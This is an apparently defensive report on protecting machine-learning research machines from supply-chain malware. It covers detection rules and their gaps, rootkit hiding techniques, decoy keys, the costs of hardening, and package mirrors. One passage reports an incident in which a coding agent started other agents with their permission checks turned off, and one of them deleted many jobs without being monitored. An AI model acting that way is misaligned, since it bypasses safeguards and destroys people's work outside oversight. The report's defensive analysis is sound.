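One of the detection rules Elastic publishes for its monitoring product, *Python Site or User Customize File Creation*, raises a low-severity alert when a program creates `sitecustomize.py` or `usercustomize.py` in certain folders. The rule's description also mentions modified files and virtual environments, but its query is narrower. It matches only new files, so adding a line to an existing `sitecustomize.py` doesn't trigger it. Under `/home`, it covers only `usercustomize.py`. A researcher who installed the October LiteLLM release in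 a virtual environment in her home directory would not have triggered the rule.

The query also excludes files written by conda, mamba and several container tools. Pip isn't on that list, so the rule should have raised an alert if someone had installed the release in the system's Python folders. However, Elastic's investigation guide, which the company produced with generative AI and then reviewed, advises teams to exempt pip and Poetry because they cause false alarms. A team that followed this advice would not have received the alert, because pip wrote the malicious file.

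A separate rule covers `.pth` files. Elastic's *Python Path File (pth) Creation* (2025) lists malicious package injection among the threats it can help detect, but Rulehound's *Python Path File (pth) Creation*, an entry in a catalogue of detection rules, describes a filter that removes files written by package managers, including pip. The filter makes sense if the attacker is already on the machine and writes the `.pth` file by hand, but it causes the rule to miss malicious packages installed with pip, since pip writes whatever the package contains.

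The filter's exemption may not apply on every machine. Pip runs inside Python, so the monitoring may record Python as the program that wrote the file. The defender can test this by building a harmless package with a `.pth` file, installing it the way researchers do, and checking whether it triggers an alert.

Removing the exemption would cause many false alerts, because legitimate hooks are very common. Both virtualenv and uv put a one-line `.pth` file in each environment they create, and that line imports a single module, just as the line in October's `cook.pth` does. Keeping a list of approved hooks and alerting only on contents that nobody has approved is more practical. The list must also include a hash of the imported module, or an attacker could reuse an approved line and change the module it imports. Researchers' own projects, installed in editable mode, would still produce some new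 hooks each week.

MITRE's *Linux Python Startup Hook Persistence via .pth and Customize Files (T1546.018)* (2025) gives a default window of two to five minutes for linking a new hook to an unexpected Python process and an outbound connection. This method works whichever program wrote the hook, including pip. It would probably have caught the October stealer if the user tried the package right away, but not if they waited until the window had passed. It may also flag legitimate work, because a researcher who installs a library and immediately downloads a model produces nearly the same sequence.

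### Twenty alerts a day

Suppose an organisation has 500 research machines that each install 40 packages a day, including dependencies. If a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of installs, the security team receives 500 × 40 × 0.001 = 20 false alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, these take an analyst five hours a day.

Suppose that malware infects one of the machines each month, which would be a very high rate, and that the rule always detects it. Over 30 days, the rule would produce one real alert and 600 false ones, so only about 0.17% of alerts would be real. An analyst who has closed several hundred false alerts will probably close the real one too. To produce only one false alert in a five-day week, the rule could be wrong just once in 100,000 installs.

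Grouping the alerts helps more than adjusting the rule. If 30 researchers install the same version of a package, the analyst needs to examine its hook only once. The team can also combine signals, for example by alerting only when a new hook appears and Python then contacts a domain that no other machine in the organisation has contacted. If one false alert in 20 meets both conditions, one a day remains, but the rule no longer detects malware that sends stolen data through GitHub, as the malicious Nx Console extension could.

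### Quasar Linux

Some malware also interferes with the records defenders rely on. Quasar Linux, which Trend Micro first described in May 2026, gives an attacker remote control of a Linux machine. It can collect SSH keys, browser cookies, cloud and Kubernetes credentials, npm and PyPI publishing tokens, and `.env` files in one pass. When it starts, it copies itself into memory, restarts from the copy and deletes the original file, so a later disk scan may not find it. It also takes the name of a Linux kernel background task, which someone reading a process list would probably skip.

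None of that requires root access, but an attacker who has root can hide the malware much more thoroughly. With root access, Quasar Linux compiles a small library on the victim's machine and adds it to `/etc/ld.so.preload`, a file that makes Linux load a library into almost every program. The library hides the malware's files and processes from tools such as `ls` and `ps`. Another library captures passwords as people sign in. The malware can also clear the system logs, and it gives its own files the date of a genuine system file.

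It can also control a second rootkit (hiding tool) that runs inside the Linux kernel through eBPF. The sample Trend Micro analysed contained only the controls, not the program that does the hiding.

The malware needs administrator rights and the compiler `gcc`, which it uses to build its libraries. Administrators can remove `gcc` from many servers, but researchers use it to build GPU software. Researchers also often have administrator rights, so a research workstation comes close to meeting both conditions.

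Monitoring software should send its records to another machine immediately, so that an attacker can't erase them by clearing the local logs. Most machines have no entries in `/etc/ld.so.preload`, so an alert for any change to that file should rarely be false. Monitoring software can also check whether a process that looks like a Linux kernel task has a program file behind it, which a genuine one doesn't. If the team suspects a rootkit, it should examine the disk from a different computer, because the infected machine's tools may give false results.

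Trend Micro sells detection products and found this malware with one of its own systems. Masiero notes in *QLNX* that the company cites no specific cases of damage. Trend Micro's analysis is good evidence of what such malware can do on a developer's machine, but it doesn't show how many machines attackers have infected.

### How soon thieves use stolen keys

Martin reports that stolen Amazon keys were tested about four and a half hours after October's LiteLLM upload, and that Wiz connected the tests with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on stolen cloud accounts at the victims' expense. Assured Intelligence (2026) reports that after the March release, Wiz saw thieves check that stolen secrets worked, then use them to explore Amazon accounts and abuse automated jobs on GitHub. In some cases the exploration began within 24 hours of the theft.

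These are the earliest uses that Wiz saw, so other thieves may have been quicker. Malware that uses the keys itself can be far quicker. In the attack that led to the malicious Nx Console, the malware used a stolen GitHub token within 74 seconds.

No analyst can respond in 74 seconds, but four and a half hours is enough if someone is on duty and the queue is short. If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, a real alert behind ten false ones waits two and a half hours. The malicious release appeared at about 04:40 in California, and the first known tests of stolen keys came at about 09:10, so a team there that started work at nine would have had about ten minutes to respond.

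A good written description of the malware takes even longer. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) presented Microsoft's analysis and detections on the evening of 23 October, about 50 hours after those tests. But PyPI had quarantined the release nearly three hours before the tests. A team that followed quarantine notices and kept records of new files could have searched all its machines for that version before the first known use of the keys. For package attacks, being able to search past records may be more useful than the live alerts.

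The search has to include containers. Cornelißen lists `latest` among the tags that pointed to infected images, so a machine could have run the malware even if nobody requested version 1.107.0 by name.

### Decoys and the issuing service's logs

A decoy credential is a real key that no person or program has a reason to use. For example, the defender creates a cloud key with no permissions, puts it in the usual credentials file under a name that no script refers to, and sets an alert on the cloud provider's logs for any attempt to use it. Malware that copies the whole file takes the decoy along with the other keys. If each machine has a different decoy, the alert also identifies the machine the key was stolen from.

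The main advantage of decoys is that they cause few false alarms. Five hundred might produce a few a month, mostly from secret scanners or curious colleagues, compared with 600 from the rule above. A coding agent that tests every key it finds could also cause a false alarm.

Decoys attract thieves, as the planted credential in the Qubitstrike campaign did. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes decoy servers on which Amazon recorded attackers using an AI tool to hunt for API keys. Those decoys were whole servers open to the internet, so they are weaker evidence that a single key planted on a laptop would attract thieves.

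A thief may also recognise a decoy. An Amazon access key encodes its account number, so a careful thief can avoid keys from well-known decoy services without trying them. Keys from an unused account that the organisation owns are harder to recognise. A thief who wants only GitHub tokens will not try a cloud decoy.

The service that issued a genuine key can log every use of it, wherever the thief is, even if the key was stolen from a machine that nobody monitors. Useful alerts include a key's first use from an unfamiliar network, or an account that never runs AI models trying to list them. These alerts are hard to interpret if a researcher uses one key on her laptop, the cluster and rented GPUs. If each place has its own credential, any use from elsewhere is suspicious. The team should copy the logs to a separate account, because an intruder may delete the originals, as the attacker at LiteLLM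 deleted job records.

The table applies each method to the October LiteLLM theft.

| Method | What it could have recorded | Earliest alert | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host monitoring | The new hook files and a connection to an unfamiliar domain | Minutes after installation | Normal installs look similar |
| Notebook command log | The install command, if someone ran it in a notebook | Minutes after installation | Doesn't contain the stealer's own code |
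| Decoy cloud key | The thief's attempt to use it | When the thief first tries it | Silent if the thief leaves it alone |
| Issuing service's log | Use of the real keys from the thief's network | When the thief first uses a key | The thief already has access |

Decoys and service logs are the easiest place to start, because they need no software on the workstation and still work when malware has hidden itself there. Both raise an alert only after the theft has begun, so the response has to be quick. When a decoy raises the alert, part of the response can be automatic, such as ending the researcher's sessions and suspending her cloud keys. The team can test the response by using a decoy from an outside network without warning the people on duty, and timing how long they take to call the researcher.

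### The privacy objection

A log of every notebook command records a researcher's failed ideas and working hours, and sometimes data about patients or other people. A manager could use it to measure productivity, and an intruder who reached it could read the whole group's unpublished work. Such a log can also collect credentials. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed in March that a logging fault could copy users' API keys in plain text into usage logs and traces, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

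A centre needs some record to tell users what an intruder did in their accounts, but this justifies a much smaller log than one that supervisors can browse. The hub can routinely keep times, accounts and destinations, and store the commands encrypted for perhaps 30 days. Opening them could require an incident number and approval from two people, one of them from outside the security team. The centre could notify the researcher afterwards unless she is a suspect.

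Cao thought that anonymising such logs and sharing them safely still needed study. Removing names isn't enough, because colleagues can often identify a researcher from her code. A group that can't agree on rules for these logs can leave out the command log and still use decoys and records from the services that issue credentials, which don't show what she writes in her notebooks.

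## Why researchers resist locked-down machines

Hardening a machine often stops researchers from working, whereas logging their notebook commands may worry them but doesn't stop them. Companies commonly harden office laptops by denying users administrator rights, allowing only approved software, limiting which parts of the internet users can reach and making them sign in again often. An accountant may not notice the first three restrictions for months, but a machine-learning researcher can run into all four in one morning.

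### What each rule interrupts

| Rule | Research task it interrupts | Likely workaround |
|---|---|---|
| No administrator rights | Installing the GPU driver or system library that a new model needs | Renting a cloud machine outside the company account |
| Approved software only | Running a program the researcher has just compiled | Moving the work to a personal laptop |
| Restricted internet access | Downloading a package, model or dataset from a new source | Connecting through a phone, or taking a colleague's copy |
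| Short sessions | Checking on a job or moving data overnight | Storing the password in a script, or creating a token that doesn't expire |

These tasks come up often. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* found that configuration problems were among the most common bugs in notebooks. People frequently fixed them by correcting a file path or requesting a different version of a library. One Google DeepMind notebook opens with a cell that installs the packages it needs on Colab, Google's hosted notebook service.

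The rules also protect a research workstation less than they protect an office laptop. Removing administrator rights would not have kept the LiteLLM malware out of the researcher's home directory, though it would make hiding harder for malware such as Quasar Linux.

Companies usually enforce the approved-software rule through binary allowlisting, in which the operating system starts a program only if its file is on a list. Python has to be on a researcher's list, and it can run a malicious package as well as her own script. A program she has just compiled isn't on the list, so it is blocked. The company could approve everything her compiler produces, but that would also approve the hiding tools that the Quasar Linux malware builds with the compiler on a victim's machine. Allowlisting still blocks most ready-made malware, including fake installers and downloaded backdoors.

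### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort and benefit to themselves and what they thought the company would gain or lose. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a point and then comply less, as if each rule used up part of a limited budget.

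*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on this work, adds that perceived effort matters more than measured effort and accumulates across tasks. A researcher who has waited two days for a driver may therefore resent touching a security key, even though the touch takes a second and protects her far more than the rule that delayed the driver. To get her to accept the key, the security team may have to drop a less useful rule.

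*Comply or die is dead* analysed interviews with 126 employees who had reasons for not complying with company policy. The main reason was that they saw security as conflicting with productive work.

These interviews are good evidence of how employees explain their behavior, but they don't measure anyone's budget or show that broken rules led to breaches. People may also prefer to say that a rule blocked their work rather than admit they forgot it. Neither study focused on machine-learning researchers. Still, the theory fits what happened at NERSC, where someone wrote a tool to automate the daily sign-in.

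### When ignoring advice is rational

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone has to follow the advice every day, but only a few people would have become victims. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours recovering. The average loss is 0.1 hours (360 seconds) per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack, even if it works perfectly.

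Herley also applied this reasoning to PayPal. He put its fraud losses at $8.8 million across 70 million active users, or about 13 cents each, which is roughly a minute's work at the US minimum wage. Customers had even less reason to make an effort when their bank refunded stolen money.

Some security advice doesn't protect against the likely attack. A strong password doesn't help if malware records keystrokes, nor does a rule against administrator rights if the malware only steals keys from the user's own folders. Researchers often know this, which makes such rules harder to defend.

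Herley's argument depends on who bears the loss. A researcher loses time to every interruption, but her employer bears most of the loss if a thief copies an unreleased model through her account, and strangers bear it if the thief publishes a malicious package in her name. She may therefore be acting rationally when she ignores a rule that would benefit everyone else.

### Settings relaxed for ease of use

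Developers of research tools face the same choice between security and convenience. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* searched 40,962 code changes in 156 repositories belonging to three Jupyter organisations and found 62 that concerned security. Most fixed flaws, but some relaxed security settings to make Jupyter easier to set up for a single user. One of these silenced warnings about encryption settings on single-user servers. The paper accepts that such changes help people who aren't security professionals, but warns against using the same settings on a public server.

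The study shows that developers sometimes trade security for convenience, but it gives no count of the changes that relaxed security. Its search would probably have missed some of them, because it began by looking for security terms in the developers' descriptions, and a developer who loosens a setting may describe the change only as a convenience.

### Competition and the standing of security teams

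A lab that slows its researchers down loses research time immediately, while its competitors may not. LiteLLM loosened its release approvals to publish more often, and an attacker took advantage days later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* argues that labs can't combine the highest level of security with productivity and national competitiveness without unprecedented coordination between companies and governments. The institute is describing a group that works on such coordination, and it provides no measurements to support the claim.

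Labs also consider speed when they design their controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stricter reviews of code changes, with the company's model, Claude, helping to review routine ones. Anthropic wrote that these measures improved its defences "without significantly reducing engineering velocity".

Another explanation is that security teams lose arguments with researchers, who produce what the company sells and can often find another job quickly. The public evidence for this is indirect. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had planned for, but staffing levels don't show whether security teams win these arguments. The company also still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, which is more informative. At OpenAI, settings that block very new packages had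 not reached two employees' machines after six weeks, though a slow rollout can have many causes.

### What RAND and newer proposals ask for

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, including Irregular's chief executive. According to the summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels, each corresponding to a more capable attacker. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insider threats. Level 5 could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

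RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and hardening the interfaces through which people use them. This also reduces friction for researchers. If only 20 of a lab's 300 researchers can access the weights, the other 280 may not need the strictest rules on their laptops, although they still hold credentials worth stealing.

Newer proposals focus on level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for data-centre standards that are "productivity-optimised" and easy to update. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, labs will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

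### What Anthropic reports about its own machines

Anthropic uses several of the controls that researchers tend to dislike. By May 2025 it had introduced binary allowlisting on employees' devices, and it wrote that the allowlist and endpoint monitoring together block "less sophisticated malware". Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten notable controls, including the allowlist and hardware security keys. Only approved company devices can sign in to systems that contain model weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour, and sensitive operations fail from unapproved networks, even with valid credentials.

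The hourly sign-in applies only to privileged cloud accounts. The company's limits on outgoing data are also narrow, covering only the environments that hold model weights. They work because weights are so large. At an assumed limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 56 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. Such a limit hardly affects a researcher who is downloading a package, but it also doesn't prevent the theft of a key, because keys are so small.

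Anthropic's protections are not designed to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders who can already access the systems that process the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter, estimates that leading AI companies are at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale.

Outsiders can't tell how consistently Anthropic applies the ten controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's next report, notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and didn't say which six. The allowlist might therefore cover every research workstation or have many exceptions.

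The review also describes an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where an employee gave a coding agent an open-ended task. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because its monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents' actions. The company found out because the jobs disappeared. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. The review doesn't explain why the instructions existed, but they show that a shortcut can stay in use after people have forgotten about it.

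In another incident, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key that gave them access to unreleased models, though they didn't reach the weights. Stricter rules on Anthropic's own laptops would not have stopped them.

Anthropic has also become less attached to fixed rules. Its February report calls the lists of required controls in its earlier policies "overly rigid". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that in May the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much extreme security would reduce productivity, but the roadmap gives no results. The company plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon, which is probably easier than isolating researchers, who need new packages and data every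 day.

### The price of ten minutes a day

If hardening takes 10 minutes a day from each of 300 researchers over 220 working days, they lose 300 × 10 × 220 = 660,000 minutes, or 11,000 hours a year, about the working time of six full-time researchers. At an assumed $150 an hour, that time costs $1.65 million.

The table shows how many incidents the rules would have to prevent to repay that cost. The losses are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range.

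| Incident | Assumed loss | Number the rules must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up one infected laptop | 100 hours, or $15,000 | 110 a year |
| Cluster closed for seven working days, costing everyone half their time | 8,400 hours, or $1.26 million | 1.3 a year |
| Malicious release sent to customers | $20 million | One every 12 years |
| Theft of an unreleased model | $1 billion | One every 600 years |

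If infected laptops are the only concern, the rules cost more than they save. If a thief could take a billion-dollar model, the rules can be worthwhile even if they prevent very few thefts. Whether they are depends on how likely a theft is and how much the rules reduce that likelihood, and a lab has little data on either. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, reducing it by a fifth saves an average of $2 million a year, which is more than the rules cost, but reducing it by a tenth saves only $1 million, which is less than they cost.

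The ten minutes lost each day are easier to measure and to change. If faster approvals cut them to two, the annual cost would fall to $330,000, and even the less effective rules would be worth having. Ten minutes is also an average, which can obscure the worst delays. Most people might only have one extra sign-in a day, while a researcher whose driver request went unanswered might lose a week.

An individual researcher loses about 37 hours a year to the rules. If she has a 5% chance of an infection that would take up two working days, her own expected loss from infection is 0.8 hours. Even if the rules prevented every infection, they would take about 46 times as much of her time as they saved. Herley's argument therefore applies to her even where the rules benefit her employer. Making the rules faster to follow will change her calculation much more than telling her more about the danger.

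### The case for strict control

The best argument for strict control is that it still works when a researcher makes a mistake, as Cloudflare's compulsory security keys did when employees gave away their passwords. If the keys had been optional, the attacker might have needed only one employee who had decided that using a key wasn't worth the trouble.

Exceptions also tend to last longer than they are needed, as Anthropic's old agent instructions did. A researcher who gets administrator rights to install one driver may still have them two years later. People may adapt to a rule more easily than they expect. The GitHub projects that chose package cooldowns kept them.

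### The case that it backfires

Opponents of strict control reply that it can push risky work onto machines the security team can't monitor. If a researcher can't compile her code on the company laptop, she may copy the code and a cloud key to her personal laptop. An infostealer there can take the key while the company's records still show a compliant laptop. Strict rules can also reduce researchers' goodwill toward the security team, which relies on them to report mistakes quickly after an incident.

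The evidence for this is mostly interviews and individual cases. None of these studies compares breaches in groups with strict and loose rules, so it isn't clear how often a workaround does more harm than the rule prevents. The objection is also much stronger against some rules than others. A ban on new software may delay a researcher's work for days, and she can easily get around it by using another computer. A required security key takes a second to use and is hard to avoid. The ban therefore needs a fast approval process, while the key requirement can stay strict.

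A security team can check which effect a new rule is having. For a month before the change and a month after, it can count requests for exceptions, the hours people wait for an answer, attempted sign-ins from personal devices, and new tokens without an expiry date. If requests rise but the last two counts stay level, researchers probably object to the rule but are following it. If requests stop while sign-ins from personal devices double, the work has probably moved to machines the team can't monitor.

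## Moving work to managed workspaces and curated package mirrors

An organisation can keep risky work off personal laptops by offering researchers a more convenient place to do it. A managed workspace is a centrally run environment, usually remote, where researchers can install libraries, compile code and launch experiments without asking permission each time. A curated mirror is the organisation's own package source, which serves only versions that have passed its checks. Together they can provide much of the protection of a locked-down laptop, but only if they are quick enough for researchers to choose them.

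### One workspace per project

The researcher opens the workspace in her browser or editor and signs in with her security key. A broker then gives credentials to the workspace, so her laptop never stores them. The credentials open only her project's data and expire when the session ends. To try a stranger's repository, she starts a separate workspace that has a GPU but no private data. Both workspaces install packages from the mirror, and a firewall blocks most other connections to the internet.

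The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed a system of this kind called the Data Safe Haven, in which each project has its own remote desktop. Its security checklist for administrators includes checks that researchers can't reach the internet from inside and that projects can't reach one another.

Data Safe Haven's *Turing security configuration* bases package access on how sensitive the data is. Tier 2 projects can install anything on PyPI, while the more sensitive Tier 3 projects can install only packages on an agreed list. Malware that runs in Tier 2 still has no easy way to send out what it steals, so a group without the staff to vet thousands of packages could start by blocking outbound connections. Blocking them is harder for machine-learning projects, because their jobs also contact model hubs and experiment trackers, and each service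 needs its own controlled route.

*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) sets out a plan to host similar environments on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, so that researchers can use its GPUs on medical records. The organisation responsible for the data would control the users and workloads. The contents of each environment would be hidden from the host system and other tenants.

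### A package request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher installs a library whose newest version is six hours old.

1. The installer asks the mirror for the library, and the mirror looks up the project's status. PyPI (2025) publishes a machine-readable status for every project, and "quarantined" marks one that is generally unsafe, for example because of malware. This project is active, so the request continues.
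2. The mirror checks the version's age against its three-day cooldown. Six hours is too recent, so it offers the previous version, which it approved last week.
3. Meanwhile, a scanner unpacks the new version on a disposable machine and looks for startup hooks, install scripts and code that is missing from the public repository. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends comparing critical packages with their source in this way. The scan finishes long before the three days are up, so it adds no delay.
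4. If the new version fixes a security flaw, she can request an exception. The person on duty confirms that a published advisory names that version, checks the scan and releases it, ideally within an hour. If she only wants a new feature, the team can allow the version in a workspace without private data.

Most of the time the researcher will notice only a slightly older version number. If she asks for a blocked version by name, the error message should show when it will become available, which version she can install now and how to request an exception. If it only reads "not found", she may assume that the mirror is broken and get the file elsewhere.

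The mirror has to check each package's age itself, because a cooldown on the researcher's machine may not work if the mirror leaves out upload dates. In the forum post *Nexus 3 as a Pypi mirror*, a user of the package server Nexus reports that it listed files without the upload dates PyPI provides. This is a single report, and newer versions may behave differently, so the team should test its own server.

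A package that isn't on the list needs a fuller review. Under Data Safe Haven's *Software approval policy*, the researcher explains what the package would let her do, whether it is the most widely supported choice and what risks it brings. A reviewer accepts or rejects the request and must explain any rejection. If the reviewer accepts it, someone proposes a change to the list, someone approves the change, and the administrators of each running system decide whether to adopt it. The policy sets no deadline for any of these steps, and a researcher may lose patience while waiting.

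Approving a package by name also has limits. Data Safe Haven's *Managing allowlists* describes the list as a text file with one package name per line. Administrators have to add every dependency too, or the installation fails. Because the file contains no version numbers, a list like this would not have stopped the poisoned LiteLLM releases at an organisation that had approved LiteLLM, unless it was combined with the age check.

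The organisation can run the mirror as a proxy, which fetches each package from PyPI when someone requests it, or as a full mirror, which copies packages in advance. Data Safe Haven's *Safe Haven Management design* uses two servers for a full mirror. The outer server can contact PyPI but accepts no incoming connections. The inner server accepts files from the outer one but can't connect to anything, so an attacker who took it over would still have no route out. This setup is slower because a first copy of all of PyPI can take two weeks and newly approved packages have to wait for the next synchronisation. A proxy suits most research, but the two-server mirror is worth the delay for work involving unreleased weights.

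### The Satellite proxy in San Diego

Engineers at the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) found users running notebooks over unencrypted connections, often on the login nodes. The centre ran an education campaign and encouraged users to set up encryption certificates or SSH tunnels, but these methods were more difficult and did not catch on. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* reports that users who had to set these up by hand would "do the easy insecure thing they've always done". The engineers then built a notebook proxy called Satellite. Notes from a JupyterHub meeting (2021) give its aim as "Make the right things easier than the wrong things".

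Satellite works in four steps:

1. The researcher runs one command on the cluster. It gets a token and a unique web address from Satellite, then submits the notebook as a job.
2. She opens the address, which shows a waiting page until the job starts.
3. The job presents the token to Satellite from its compute node, and Satellite connects the address to that node.
4. Her browser reaches the notebook over an encrypted connection. Satellite removes the link after a set time, which can't exceed the cluster's limit for a job.

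Satellite accepts token requests only from inside the cluster and forwards traffic only to machines in the cluster. It gives each notebook its own subdomain. Traffic between Satellite and the compute node is unencrypted, but it crosses an internal network that already carries users' home directories.

More than 60 people used Satellite at a summer course in 2020, and it went into production that autumn. SDSC's *galyleo*, the guide to the current launch command, shows it running on two clusters in July 2025, with a version in one cluster's web portal. CAIDA, an internet research centre, used it for a course in 2026. Satellite has lasted, although SDSC still calls it a prototype in its documentation. The evidence that it changed researchers' behaviour is weaker, because the paper lists usage metrics as future work and doesn't count how many researchers stopped launching notebooks the old way.

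As with Jupyter's own links, a thief who gets the complete address may be able to open the notebook. CAIDA warns its students that closing the browser tab doesn't end the job. Its main concern is that an idle notebook costs as much as a busy one, but the notebook also keeps running for anyone with the link. The launch command can also start a notebook from a container in a public registry, so a centre that adds a package mirror would have to control that route separately.

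An older portal at MIT protects against a stolen link by checking who is connecting. *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2017) describes a firewall that lets a user reach a notebook only if she started it or belongs to its group. Loading Jupyter took 4.5 seconds through the portal and 3.4 seconds directly. Users said the extra second was acceptable because they had nothing to set up, though the paper doesn't report how many users said this.

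### What labs and secure environments have measured

OpenAI moved research workloads into stricter environments in 2026, after a security incident that also involved Hugging Face. OpenAI was mainly concerned about what its own models might do, but the design also suits code from strangers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges, and arranged its networks so that breaking into one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet.

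OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened these environments and extended its monitoring. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't say how long the delays lasted in total or how much they cost. In August, many workloads for its upcoming Astra models were still on hold, waiting for engineers to move them.

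Anthropic has tried to measure the disruption to research before moving everyone. Its job advertisement *Security Labs Engineer* describes engineers who work inside research teams, record where extreme isolation breaks the teams' work and keep a "pain-point registry". Anthropic wrote in October that its prototype environments focused on running workloads rather than matching physical security, so any figure it publishes may understate the full disruption.

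Operators of secure data environments have more experience but also publish few measurements. In *Alan Turing Institute Data Safe Haven*, the institute assesses its own environment against SATRE, a British framework for such environments, and lists active monitoring of service quality as a possible improvement. An organisation planning a move will therefore have to measure its own delays from the start.

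### A laptop, a workspace or a separate machine

| | Hardened laptop | Remote workspace | Separate machine for risky code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Malware that gets through can read everything the researcher can | Malware in the workspace reaches one project and credentials that soon expire | Malware finds little, unless she copies keys or data there |
| Speed | Fast until she needs an exception | Fast for large jobs, but typing may lag on a poor connection | Fast, but she has to move files between machines |
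| Cost | Staff time for exceptions and support | Servers and a team to run them | A second computer or a virtual machine for each user |
| Offline work | Yes | No | Yes, if the machine is local |

Most groups will need both a remote workspace for private data and weights and a separate machine, which can be a disposable virtual machine, for unfamiliar repositories. The laptop can then have fewer restrictions because it stores less, and a researcher on a long flight can still use it to work on a small public dataset. It still needs security updates and endpoint monitoring, because malware on it can control any workspace the researcher has open.

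### How the arrangement fails

A mirror can go on serving malware after PyPI has removed it. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that some mirroring methods, including the tool Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions. In May 2024, *IntelliRadar* (2024) counted more than 1,000 malicious packages on public mirrors, including 781 on Tsinghua University's mirror in China. At the time, mirrors received no formal notice of removals, but they can now read PyPI's status markers. Checking the mirror's contents against those markers every day will find most leftover packages. A mirror that hasn't synchronised recently may also be missing security fixes.

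The marker covers a whole project, so PyPI stops serving the good versions along with the bad one. A mirror can keep experiments running by continuing to serve versions approved long before the attack, but someone should first confirm that the attacker didn't alter those as well.

Researchers can also side-load packages by uploading a file from a laptop, copying a colleague's environment or installing directly from a code repository. The team can find these packages by comparing the hashes of installed files with the mirror's records. If several people have side-loaded the same library, the approval process is probably too slow.

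When researchers move work to personal machines, they leave a gap in the workspace records. A researcher who pushes code every day but hasn't opened her workspace for three weeks is working somewhere else. Asking her what the workspace can't do is better than starting with a reprimand, since other people probably have the same problem.

A central package server also concentrates risk, because an attacker who controls it can send malware to every researcher at once. Artifactory, JFrog's widely used package server, had several serious flaws in 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks*, describes two that let attackers falsify package information across repositories. Another flaw let attackers bypass authentication, and Kovacs (2026), in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attacks began within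 days of its disclosure. Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that the US agency CISA added the authentication flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September.

Later that month, *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) reported an intrusion into a package server run by an open-source foundation. A package server can also give attackers a way out of an isolated network. JFrog confirmed that OpenAI's models had found previously unknown flaws in self-hosted Artifactory servers that could give unintended internet access.

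The mirror server therefore needs security fixes within hours, and ordinary workspaces should not be able to reach its administration page. A separate machine can compare the hashes of the mirror's files with PyPI's, and any mismatch for the same version is a serious warning sign. Lock files with hashes also give some protection.

An attacker can steal the session that opens the workspace. Signs of this include one session in use from two networks and an unusually large export. Keeping sessions short limits how long a stolen one works. The workspace can also log each export and require the security key again before anyone copies data out, but an intruder can still read whatever appears on the screen.

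### The order of the rollout

1. Start with the mirror, because it changes researchers' work the least. For two weeks it can record what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The team can then approve the common packages in advance.
2. Enforce the mirror's rules, and offer workspaces for unfamiliar code to anyone who wants one. These contain no private data, so nobody has to move a project before using them.
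3. Move a few of the people who can publish software or read unreleased weights. For a month, they record every task that fails. After fixing the most common problems, the team moves the rest of that group, then everyone else.
4. Close the old routes. Until the team revokes the laptops' standing access to project data, a thief can ignore the workspace and use the old keys.

OpenAI stopped workloads until they met the new standard, which is reasonable when the danger is immediate. For most groups, keeping the old route open alongside the new one for a month will cause less disruption, provided the old one has a set closing date.

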